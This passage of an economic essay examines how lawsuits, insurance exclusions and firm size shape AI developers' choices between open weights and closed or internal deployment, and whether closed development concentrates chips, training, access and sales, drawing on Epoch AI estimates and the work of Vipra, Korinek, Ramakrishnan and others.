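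Anyone can also copy an AI model's published weights for almost nothing, whereas a company that wanted to replace a vaccine needed a factory and a licence, and an implant maker had to test any substitute material. If an American developer stopped publishing its models, other companies could still use and improve the existing ones. A model that the developer had only hosted would be harder to copy, although rivals might try distillation.

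Implants, vaccines and aircraft all needed government approval before sale, and regulators collected reports of injuries or crashes afterwards. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2008 that the FDA's strictest form of approval protects makers of medical devices from most suits under state law. Cato Institute (2024) summarized research that found suits over those devices then declined, which prevented the fall in new products that litigation would have caused. Frontier developers have no comparable protection, and outsiders depend much more on those developers for information about accidents. The lack of clear evidence of secrecy among vaccine and aircraft makers is therefore only weakly reassuring about AI.

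The possible losses are also much larger. A model that helped someone cause an epidemic could do more damage than any company could pay for, and the history of jaw implants and light aircraft doesn't show how a developer would respond to that risk. But if 40 families each won $10 million from OpenAI, the total would be $400 million, a little over a quarter of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors for pirated books. Suits of that size look more like the moderate liability that accompanied more research in Viscusi and Moore's study.

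Many of the victims would also be strangers to the developer. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that the case for product liability is weak for many products, partly because customers avoid sellers whose goods they know to be dangerous. That pressure on sellers is weaker when the product hurts someone who never bought it. A bank might keep paying for a useful AI model even if criminals used the same model to rob other people. The 1994 aircraft law made a similar distinction, limiting suits by people who had been aboard an old plane but not by people on the ground.

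## How firm size, insurance and insolvency alter the burden

The shortage of implant materials hurt the largest device makers least. If lawsuits similarly cost small AI developers more relative to their income, small firms could close or never start, concentrating the industry without making any developer more secretive. But a firm with few assets cannot pay large damages, so liability can also be a smaller burden for a small developer than for a large one.

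### Costs that do not grow with sales

Suppose lawyers, document searches and compliance staff cost a developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, and 50 per cent for one with $100 million. The smaller company might have to close even if it won every case.

Legal costs are only partly fixed. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will probably be involved in more deaths than one with 10,000, so its developer will face more suits. But the cost of defending each suit depends much less on the defendant's size. A start-up, like a large firm, has to preserve records, hire experts and let the other side question its executives. The start-up Ross Intelligence, for example, closed long before any court decided whether it had infringed copyright.

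Revenue growth can quickly reduce the burden of a settlement. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors was about a third of its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* gives its revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, of which the settlement is 9 per cent.

Fixed legal costs probably matter little among frontier developers, since a company that can raise the billions needed to train a frontier model can also afford lawyers. These costs are a greater threat to companies that train smaller models or build products on other developers' models.

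### Promises to customers

A large developer can also offer its customers an indemnity, a promise to pay if someone sues them for using its product. In December 2023 Anthropic promised to defend business customers against claims that its models' output, or the data used to train them, infringed copyright or other intellectual property rights. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM, Adobe and Shutterstock had already made similar promises, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

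An indemnity is worth no more than the assets of the company that gives it. If an advertising agency fears a $30 million copyright claim, an indemnity from a start-up with $10 million can cover at most a third of it. The agency may reasonably choose a larger supplier even if the start-up's model is slightly better.

Indemnities are poorly suited to open-weight models. They generally protect only paying customers, and Anthropic's terms exclude claims that arise from a customer's changes to its service or output. A developer that gives its weights away earns no direct revenue from them to fund an indemnity, and one of the main reasons people download the model is that they are free to modify it.

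Large developers have less of an advantage in injury cases. The indemnities Mondaq describes cover intellectual property, not deaths or cyberattacks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that AI suppliers cap their own liability by contract, leaving business customers with much of the remaining risk.

### Evidence from data-protection law

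The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, provides empirical evidence of how legal risk affects large and small suppliers. Websites use outside companies to place advertisements, count visitors and host content. When enforcement began on 25 May 2018, letting those companies handle personal data became costlier and legally riskier. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, suggest that large suppliers might benefit because they have more resources for compliance and because websites may prefer them for their better products.

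The published version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 leading websites. A week after enforcement began, the sites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and concentration, measured by adding up the squares of the suppliers' market shares, rose by 17 per cent. On this measure, a market divided equally among four suppliers scores 2,500. If one supplier had 70 per cent and the other three had 10 per cent each, the market would score 5,200.

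In a 2022 version of the study, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg report that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the law, treats the 17 per cent rise as a sign that smaller firms are increasingly disadvantaged. That conclusion fits advertising better than the market as a whole.

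The study is most relevant to businesses choosing an AI supplier. A careless supplier can get a website into legal trouble, just as a defective model can make the company selling a chatbot built on it liable. Both businesses therefore have a reason to choose a supplier that looks legally safe.

The study is a weaker guide to suits against the developers themselves. The GDPR applied to suppliers of every size, whereas injured people choose whom to sue and have mostly chosen large companies. The economists also measured how many websites used each supplier, not which supplier had the best technology, so their results are relevant to concentration of sales but hardly to concentration of capability.

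### Firms that cannot pay

Suppose a start-up with $20 million in assets releases a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the start-up cannot lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay only $200,000. A $1 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the start-up only $100,000, so it has no financial reason to install the safeguard. A company that could pay the full $1 billion would save an expected $5 million.

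In a 1986 paper, Shavell gave the name "judgment-proof problem" to cases where a firm lacks the assets to pay for all the harm it might cause. Such a firm has too much reason to engage in risky activities and little reason to buy insurance, because most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

The start-up in this example has a λ of 0.02. In the earlier worked example, the firm stopped publishing weights when λ passed 0.5, or about 0.11 when open weights were more dangerous, so a start-up with the same choices would publish in both cases. Liability would push rich developers towards secrecy while poorer ones kept publishing. This would spread capability more widely, but it would also leave the public exposed to the releases that do the most damage.

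Plaintiffs add to this difference by pursuing defendants who can pay. Many injury lawyers work for a share of the award, so they gain little by suing a company with little money. Megan Garcia sued Google as well as the much smaller company that ran Character.AI. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in Google's search results described a nonexistent lawsuit against Wolf River. A start-up with a rich partner may therefore attract suits that its own assets would not justify, and the partner has a reason to insist on safeguards.

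Lawsuits can harm a start-up even if it has few assets. Its owners can lose the whole company, which may discourage investors, and it has to pay its lawyers long before any verdict.

### When a large firm faces ruin

Even the largest developers could not pay for the worst accidents. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 per cent risk of an accident, which would cause $1 trillion in property damage under the first option and $5 trillion under the second, more profitable one. Under strict liability, either accident would cost the developer everything it owned. If it had $800 billion, its expected loss would be $8 billion either way. It would therefore choose the more dangerous release for an extra $1 billion in profit, even though this would add $40 billion to the expected harm.

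Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives here, because a developer that chose the safer release might persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care. If that choice improved its chance of escaping liability by 20 percentage points, the developer would save $1.6 billion on average, more than the extra profit from the less safe release. He adds that a company's lawyers would have more influence under negligence, since they could tell executives that careful testing might save the company from bankruptcy.

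In another of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The first four columns of the table follow from his figures, and the last two show what the firm would expect to lose under strict liability.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Firm's expected loss of assets | Firm's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
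| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the firm chooses the basic measures because they have the lowest total cost. Society would be better off with the comprehensive measures, which cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800 million of expected harm.

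Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would give the firm a significant incentive to adopt either the advanced or the comprehensive measures, but his figures support this only for the advanced ones. If courts excused a firm that had taken the advanced measures, its total cost would fall to $50 million, less than the $60 million for the basic measures. Negligence reduces the judgment-proof problem but doesn't solve it, because even guaranteed immunity would not justify spending $200 million on the comprehensive measures when a firm that did nothing would expect to lose only $100 million.

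A company that expects to go bankrupt has even less to lose. Suppose it has $100 million and is about to owe $150 million in damages. It could rush out a product with a 20 per cent chance of earning $200 million and an 80 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm. On average, the launch would do $40 million more harm than good. But the owners would otherwise end up with nothing, and the launch gives them a one-in-five chance of keeping $150 million. A very large judgment could therefore make a struggling developer more reckless.

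### Insurers step back

Insurance can help with both fixed costs and insolvency. It lets a small company pay a predictable premium instead of risking a ruinous judgment, and it provides money for victims the company could not compensate. The legal think tank LawAI notes that insurers can also require audits and safety standards, and charge careful companies less. The usual objection is that an insured company may take less care because somebody else pays for its accidents.

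Most business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Aon, a large insurance broker, estimates that over 90 per cent of the AI risks that insurers cover are "silent" in this way (Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation from a company's general liability policy (National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*). By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states (Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*). CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI.

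Insurers do not always use the exclusions they file. AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to apply its own, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. But Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, have promised to cover security failures that AI causes. This cover often has low limits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, so a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

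A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. CSIS puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer, which might cover most of what a start-up could lose but is far too little for OpenAI. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told The Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His business gives him an interest in drawing attention to the shortage, but Aon also says insurers don't have enough capacity to cover developers.

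The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million in insurance coverage for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the report contained conflicting estimates, so the exact figure is uncertain. A single case could use up most of that coverage. In 2025 a Florida jury awarded more than $240 million over one fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, according to the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff in Tufts Now.

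OpenAI has considered insuring itself by setting aside investors' money, possibly in a captive, an insurance company it would own (Insurance Journal (2025)). A captive would reserve money for victims but would not transfer the risk to anyone outside OpenAI. Few start-ups have enough money to do the same. According to the blog thezvi, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so its settlement with authors amounted to little more than 1 per cent of that. It also had commitments of about $800 billion for computing power, so not all of the money is available for lawsuits.

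Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also said that it might be unable to insure some AI risks at a reasonable price, or at all, which could leave it with large uninsured losses (National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Such warnings are weak evidence on their own, but insurers have made the same point independently.

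Concentration makes AI harder to insure. Aon's Kevin Kalinich says insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in a widely used model. If businesses relied on twenty unrelated models instead of three, a fault in one model would affect fewer businesses.

Insurance could also affect secrecy. Insurers often test a model before they agree to cover it, which lets at least one outsider see how it fails. CSIS considers insurers' lack of information the most fundamental obstacle to covering AI. But David Sacks, an investor on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover executives' personal liability because of a safety problem reported internally. He sees this as a way to make companies take such reports seriously, though it might also discourage employees from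 writing them.

### When each effect dominates

Whether liability favours large or small firms depends heavily on the size of a typical claim. Suppose a small developer has $100 million in revenue and $100 million in assets, while a large one has $50 billion in revenue and can pay any claim. Both cause harm in proportion to their revenue, averaging $4 million a year for the small firm and $2 billion for the large one. Each also has fixed legal costs of $1 million a year. The harm could consist of many small injuries, or of rare $2 billion disasters, in which case the small firm has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing one each year.

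| | Many small injuries | Rare disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm's expected damages | $4 million | $0.2 million |
| Small firm's total cost as a share of revenue | 5% | 1.2% |
| Large firm's expected damages | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Large firm's total cost as a share of revenue | 4% | 4% |

The small firm has the lighter burden when the damages it escapes exceed its fixed legal costs. With rare disasters, it escapes $3.8 million a year in damages and spends $1 million on lawyers. With small injuries, it escapes nothing, so the fixed costs put it at a disadvantage. Most suits over chatbots resemble the small-injury case, while a cyberattack on a power grid would resemble the rare-disaster case.

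Cheap insurance for ordinary claims would help the small firm in the first case, but exclusions remove that help. In the second case, the small firm's advantage can become a disadvantage if customers avoid suppliers that could not compensate them after a disaster.

Neither effect is likely to decide which frontier developers stay in business. Their legal bills are small compared with what they spend on computing power, and they have enough money to be worth suing. Fixed costs could still drive out smaller companies, which would concentrate sales in fewer firms without changing who can build the most capable models.

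In the worst disasters, even frontier developers are in the small firm's position. If victims could collect only Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, they would recover about 13 per cent of a $1 trillion loss and less than 3 per cent of a $5 trillion loss. In the worked example with the more dangerous open weights, the firm would have just enough reason to switch to hosted access if it expected to pay 13 per cent of the loss, but not if it expected to pay 3 per cent.

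## Whether closed development concentrates capability

Closed development may concentrate some things and not others. For example, chip ownership can become more concentrated while customers spread across more suppliers.

### Chips, training, access and sales

The table's index is the sum of squared market shares, which Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg also used in their study of website suppliers. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the American antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

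| | Measure | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Ownership of the world's AI chips, end of 2025 | Google 25%; Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle 46% between them | At least 1,150 |
| Ability to train frontier models | Computing power used by five leading developers, end of 2025 | OpenAI 28%, Google 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16%, SpaceX 10% | 2,200 |
| Access to models | Visits to chatbot websites, spring 2026 | ChatGPT 54%, Gemini 27%, Claude 8% | 3,700 |
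| Sales | Worldwide revenue from generative AI, August 2026 | Anthropic 33%, OpenAI 20% | About 1,450, before adding other sellers |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI puts the combined share of the five largest American owners, including Google, at 71 per cent. If the other four held equal shares, the index would be about 1,150, and any uneven split would make it higher.

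OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a developer can train a model without owning the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power each developer uses, whoever owns it. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and SpaceX's AI division had about 600,000. Google's figure is very uncertain, but even at the top of Epoch's range the index would rise only to about 2,450. The index is based on shares of the five developers' combined total, which excludes Chinese developers, Mistral, and the internal labs at Microsoft and Amazon. Including them would lower the index.

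Visits to chatbot websites have become much less concentrated, though they are an imperfect measure of access because they show which models people choose, not which ones they could use. Figures in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* imply that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration fell from about 6,100 to 3,700, mostly because Google's Gemini gained users. Fortune (2026) reports a similar change in mobile apps, where ChatGPT's share fell from 69 to 45 per cent in a year.

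Control over the very best models is more concentrated than these figures suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, in November 2026. Those two companies therefore decided who could use the highest-scoring models and on what terms.

The sales figures are the least certain. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at over $40 billion, in a market of nearly $200 billion. These figures exaggerate Anthropic's lead because, when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue while OpenAI counts only its own share. The market also includes companies that sell products built on somebody else's model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Anthropic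 take 89 per cent of the revenue among 34 AI start-ups, a group that excludes Google and Microsoft.

The leading company differs between two surveys of business customers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of business use in 2025 at 40 per cent, OpenAI's at 27 per cent and Google's at 21 per cent, AIgazine reports. Another investor, a16z, surveyed 100 large companies and put OpenAI's share of spending at 56 per cent, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Each investor owns a stake in the company that led its survey. Both surveys imply a concentration index of at least 2,800, which means the business market is highly concentrated.

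### Why costs favour large developers

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) is an early economic account of why so few companies build the best models. A developer has to pay for computing power, data and staff before it has any customers, but each additional customer costs relatively little to serve, so the average cost per customer falls as the developer grows.

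Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and $40 a year to serve each user. With a billion users, the developer spends $50 per user in the first year. A newcomer with 50 million users would spend $240. If the newcomer matched a price of $50, it would lose $190 on each user without knowing whether it would ever attract enough users to break even.

A developer can also adapt one model to many industries more cheaply than separate companies could each build their own. It can use customers' conversations to improve its next model, although Vipra and Korinek thought this mattered much less than the cost of training. Skilled researchers are scarce, and a newcomer may have to pay them much more to leave a market leader.

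Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They expected strong competition among cheaper models behind the frontier. They also warned that if models could improve themselves, even slightly, the companies that invested most at the start could gain a lasting lead.

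### Testing the prediction on 2026 data

The cost of entry has risen steeply. Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate that training GPT-4 cost over $100 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put capital spending by the largest cloud and internet companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected more than $1 trillion for 2027.

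By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors, according to thezvi. Its spending commitments include at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion on capacity from SpaceX into 2029, Hindustan Times reports. The Wall Street Journal counted about $450 billion of cloud agreements in total, while thezvi puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at about $800 billion. On either figure, a newcomer would need backing on a scale that very few companies have ever obtained.

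A developer might not need all the money at once. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as an example to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' growth, even though their spending plans far exceed their profits. But Anthropic already had popular products and fast-growing revenue to show investors. The largest technology companies are also stretching their budgets. Their infrastructure spending has been growing by about 70 per cent a year, while the cash from their operations has been growing by 23 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

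Recent evidence gives less support to the other half of the cost argument. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve customers and half for research and training. Serving customers is therefore a large expense that grows with their number, which makes AI less like ordinary software and puts small firms at less of a disadvantage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also reports that chip rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

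No monopoly has appeared either. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the leading developers, with Meta spending heavily to catch up. Three years later, Epoch's list of the five developers with the most computing power includes those four and SpaceX, which bought xAI. Anthropic was far smaller than OpenAI in 2023 but had passed it in reported revenue by the summer of 2026. The top group has stayed small and stable, but its members have changed places and gained a competitor even as costs multiplied.

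The ability to rent chips partly explains this. Anthropic became a leading developer without owning data centres, using capacity from Google and later from SpaceX, both of which sell competing models. A newcomer with enough money could do the same. But when demand exceeds supply, data-centre owners can decide which developers grow. They also buy a large share of new chips. Nvidia's four or five biggest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

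The use of AI computing power may soon become more concentrated. The five developers probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic together accounting for 15 to 20 per cent. In Epoch's illustration, these two start with 20 per cent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Epoch calls the illustration naive, and chip makers may be unable to make chips fast enough.

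### How far open models lag

Whether closed development concentrates capability depends on how long outsiders take to match a model that its developer withholds. Epoch estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months before late 2025 and by about four months in 2026. Epoch's capabilities index has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so a four-month lag equals about five points.

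That lag matters little to most customers. A company that wants a chatbot to answer routine questions may not notice it. It matters more in a contest where being slightly better can decide the result, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software before a criminal does. The lag is also longer for hacking skills. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six or seven months earlier.

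That figure suggests how long a developer can keep hacking skills in a few hands by restricting access. If open developers keep pace and don't restrict their own models, anyone may be able to download a model with skills like GPT-6 Cyber's by mid-2027. A half-year delay still gives defenders time to fix vulnerable software.

Test scores may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Vipra and Korinek describe small models that researchers trained on ChatGPT's answers in 2023. These seemed to rival ChatGPT on common questions but lacked its breadth. Current open models are far more capable, but training one to do well on familiar tests could still make it seem more capable than it is.

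The short lag is surprising because Chinese companies, which publish many of the best open models, own so few chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's largest site. Chinese developers can rent capacity abroad, and the estimates omit some smuggled chips. Following a leader is also cheaper than leading, because the follower knows what is possible and can learn from published research and from the outputs of the leader's models.

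This last advantage depends on hosted access. Rivals can't train on the answers of a model that only its developer can use, so a general move to internal deployment could lengthen the lag as well as delay when rivals start to catch up. Withholding only the weights would have much less effect.

### Who uses open models and who pays for them

Open models' share of use depends heavily on which users are counted. In mid-2025 closed models handled 87 per cent of business workloads, according to Menlo's figures in The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. On OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models, Chinese models' share rose from around 20 per cent in June 2025 to 48 per cent a year later, Evli reports, citing Bloomberg. Not every Chinese model has open weights, and OpenRouter attracts people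 who like to compare models and prices. Its figures exclude ChatGPT subscribers and companies that buy directly from Anthropic.

Download counts are even harder to interpret, because a copy that serves a million customers counts the same as one that is never used. Developers had derived about 160,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen by August 2025, which shows that many people adapt open weights, but not how much the resulting models are used.

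Open models bring in far less revenue than their use would suggest. Evli estimates the revenue of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) to be on the order of a billion dollars, a tiny fraction of Anthropic's. Epoch counts six leading Chinese companies and includes more kinds of income, and it estimates their total at about 10 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

Open models have a smaller share of revenue than of use because any company with suitable chips can host them, so competition pushes their price towards the cost of running them. If open models handled half of all requests at a tenth of the price of closed ones, they would take 9 per cent of the revenue. A measure based on sales would then show a concentrated market, even though models that nobody controlled handled half of the requests.

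Someone still has to pay to train a model that is given away. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* explains that Chinese developers earn money mainly from cloud services, project contracts and computing power, while American developers depend on subscriptions and usage fees. Vipra and Korinek thought Meta gave away Llama partly because outside developers' improvements would help its own products, especially advertising.

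Open models therefore depend on companies that expect to profit from something other than the models themselves. That makes the supply of open models less secure than their current lag behind closed models suggests. If a few Chinese developers decided that their best models were too valuable to give away, as Meta did with Muse Spark, the lag could grow from months to years without any change in the law.

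### What open weights spread

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that publishing a model's weights spreads the power to decide how it should behave, because anyone can adapt it, and that it can make markets for AI products more competitive. They also recognised that open models would do little about concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power.

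A Chatham House essay from the same year adds that adapting a model costs far less than building one, so smaller companies can enter a business they otherwise could not. It mentions a collaborative model that works in 46 languages and a Māori organisation that builds its own language tools. A frontier developer might never find it profitable to serve the communities these projects serve.

Open weights can also help customers who never use them. Suppose a hospital pays $1 million a year for a closed model and could run an open one for $400,000, including the staff to maintain it. If the open model works nearly as well, the hospital can demand a discount. The closed developer keeps the customer and its share of use, but has less power over the price.

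A customer's threat to switch suppliers has to be believable, and customers do not switch often. Only 11 per cent of the teams in Menlo's mid-2025 survey had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Some may have been satisfied, and others may have built too much around one company's model to switch easily.

The 2026 figures support Kapoor and colleagues' reservation about chips. Open models became much better and more popular while the five largest owners of computing power increased their share of the world's total. Downloading a model also doesn't provide the data, staff or machines needed to train the next one, although a skilled team can start from published weights instead of from scratch.

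Chips matter even when everyone has the same model. A university with 1,000 H100s and a company with a million can both run GLM-5.3, but the company can run a thousand times as many copies, so it could work on a thousand research problems for every one the university takes on. As AI systems do more work without supervision, the number of copies an organization can afford to run may matter more than its access to the weights.

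### Models that the public cannot use

Published comparisons probably understate the gap between developers' staff and everyone else, because they cover only models that outsiders can test. Suppose a developer uses a model in-house for three months before selling it, and open developers match it four months after that. People who rely on open weights are then seven months behind the developer's staff, which corresponds to eight or nine points on Epoch's index.

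The gap between developers' internal models and their publicly available ones is hard to measure. Anthropic offered a version of Mythos to the public less than three months after giving selected partners access, but it had been using the model internally before then. OpenAI has announced models that it later shelved. A developer could also have a better model that it has never mentioned, and no public index would include it.

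The gap matters most if unreleased models speed up research. According to thezvi, the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is to use AI to build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. OpenAI's researchers seem to be moving in the same direction. Epoch found that their use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling about once a month. This growth may not mean faster research, since agents can use a lot of computing power on work that produces nothing useful.

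Even a small difference in speed could turn a short lag into a long one. Suppose a leading developer is five points ahead of its followers, who improve by 15 points a year. If access to an unreleased model lets the leader improve by 18 points a year, its lead will be 11 points after two years. The followers would then be almost nine months behind, up from four. If the leader sold the model, its rivals could use it too and the difference in speed would shrink.

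A shortage of computing power gives developers another reason to keep a model in-house, because a chip serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. Demand already exceeded supply in April 2026, Axios reports, so a developer may sometimes gain more from giving its best model to its own researchers than from selling it. In the earlier worked example, heavy liability could push the firm to keep a model internal if using it in-house was nearly as profitable as selling it. AI-assisted research makes such cases more likely, so lawsuits could affect access more in future than they seem to have so far.

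Restricted access gives selected customers a smaller version of the same advantage. Mythos Preview's early partners could protect millions of people by fixing widely used software, but a start-up selling security tools had to compete with partners that had a better model. The public benefits more when the partners maintain software that everyone uses than when they use the model to compete.

### Economic and political power

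Critics of closed development worry about market power and political influence as well as high prices. Vipra and Korinek point out that a company controlling a leading model can cut off businesses that depend on it, or enter their markets and deny its new competitors access to the model. Its size also gives it lobbying power, which it may use to seek safety rules that are sensible in themselves but that only large companies can afford to follow.

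The Chatham House essay warns that owners of AI companies have become so influential in public debate that some parts of government treat them as the only people worth consulting. Officials who rely on a few developers to explain the technology may find it hard to tell when those developers are asking for something that mainly benefits themselves.

If AI systems do a large part of a country's work, control over them could matter much more than control over an ordinary product. A company with exclusive use of the best model might out-research its rivals, predict markets better than other investors or produce unusually persuasive political messages. Open models would give others some of these abilities, but if they lagged the best model by several months, the company could still have a large advantage in anything that depends on acting first.

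The main reply is that spreading a dangerous ability can be worse than concentrating it. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a model to attack hospitals. Giving the model to 10 million people would equip about 100 attackers, and the developer could not take it back if it had published the weights. Giving it to 50 carefully chosen companies would probably equip none. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, even a single attacker might cause unacceptable harm.

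Vipra and Korinek accept part of this reply. Competition can push companies to release models quickly and spend less on safety, so a company with few rivals may have more time to be careful. A monopolist also tends to sell less than a competitive market would, which is normally bad for the public but can be good when the product harms other people. But a monopolist's customers cannot leave if it is careless, and a single error could affect every business that uses its model.

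The two sides partly describe different dangers. Restricting a model reduces the number of people who can misuse it but increases what each of them could do with it. A criminal with a downloaded model faces police, security companies and banks that have similar models, but a government or company with a much better model than anyone else's might face nobody able to stop it. The case for spreading a capability is therefore strongest where defenders benefit from it at least as much as attackers, as they may with programming skills, and weakest where defence is slow, as with new diseases.

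A company that privately owns a model can still be subject to political control. In June 2026, the American government used a single order to get Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. It could not have forced the withdrawal of a model whose weights were already on thousands of computers abroad. Closed development may give more power to both the developer and the government that can regulate it, and people in other countries have little influence over either.

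Regulation could also limit such power without open weights. Vipra and Korinek propose that regulators treat the most advanced developers somewhat like public utilities, with rules on price, quality and equal access. This would give customers some protection from an abusive supplier without criminals getting a copy of the model. But the regulator would need to know a lot about unreleased models, and the few companies it supervised would have a strong incentive to try to influence it.

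### How much came before the lawsuits

Most of the concentration is older than the litigation. OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, saying it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text. The wave of copyright suits over generative AI began more than three years later, in November 2022. In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek described a market with a handful of leading developers, all linked to large technology companies. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI more than a year after that, in October 2024.

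Competition had also begun to make developers more secretive. Google was responding to a rival's success rather than a lawsuit when it restricted publication of its AI research. Vipra and Korinek note that the company had long published this research freely, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it decided to hold papers back until it had turned the work into products.

Some measures of concentration have risen since the suits began, and others have fallen. The five largest owners held 63 per cent of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch. ChatGPT lost much of its share of chatbot use to Gemini over roughly the period in which families began suing OpenAI. OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent in mid-2025, according to Menlo, though that market has remained concentrated because Anthropic has since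 gained share.

Lawsuits are unlikely to explain the increase in chip ownership, because a suit over a chatbot gives Amazon or Oracle no reason to buy more chips. Demand for AI is a much better explanation. Government policy has also mattered. China's share of the world's computing power has fallen, probably in part because American export controls at times stopped Nvidia's official sales there.

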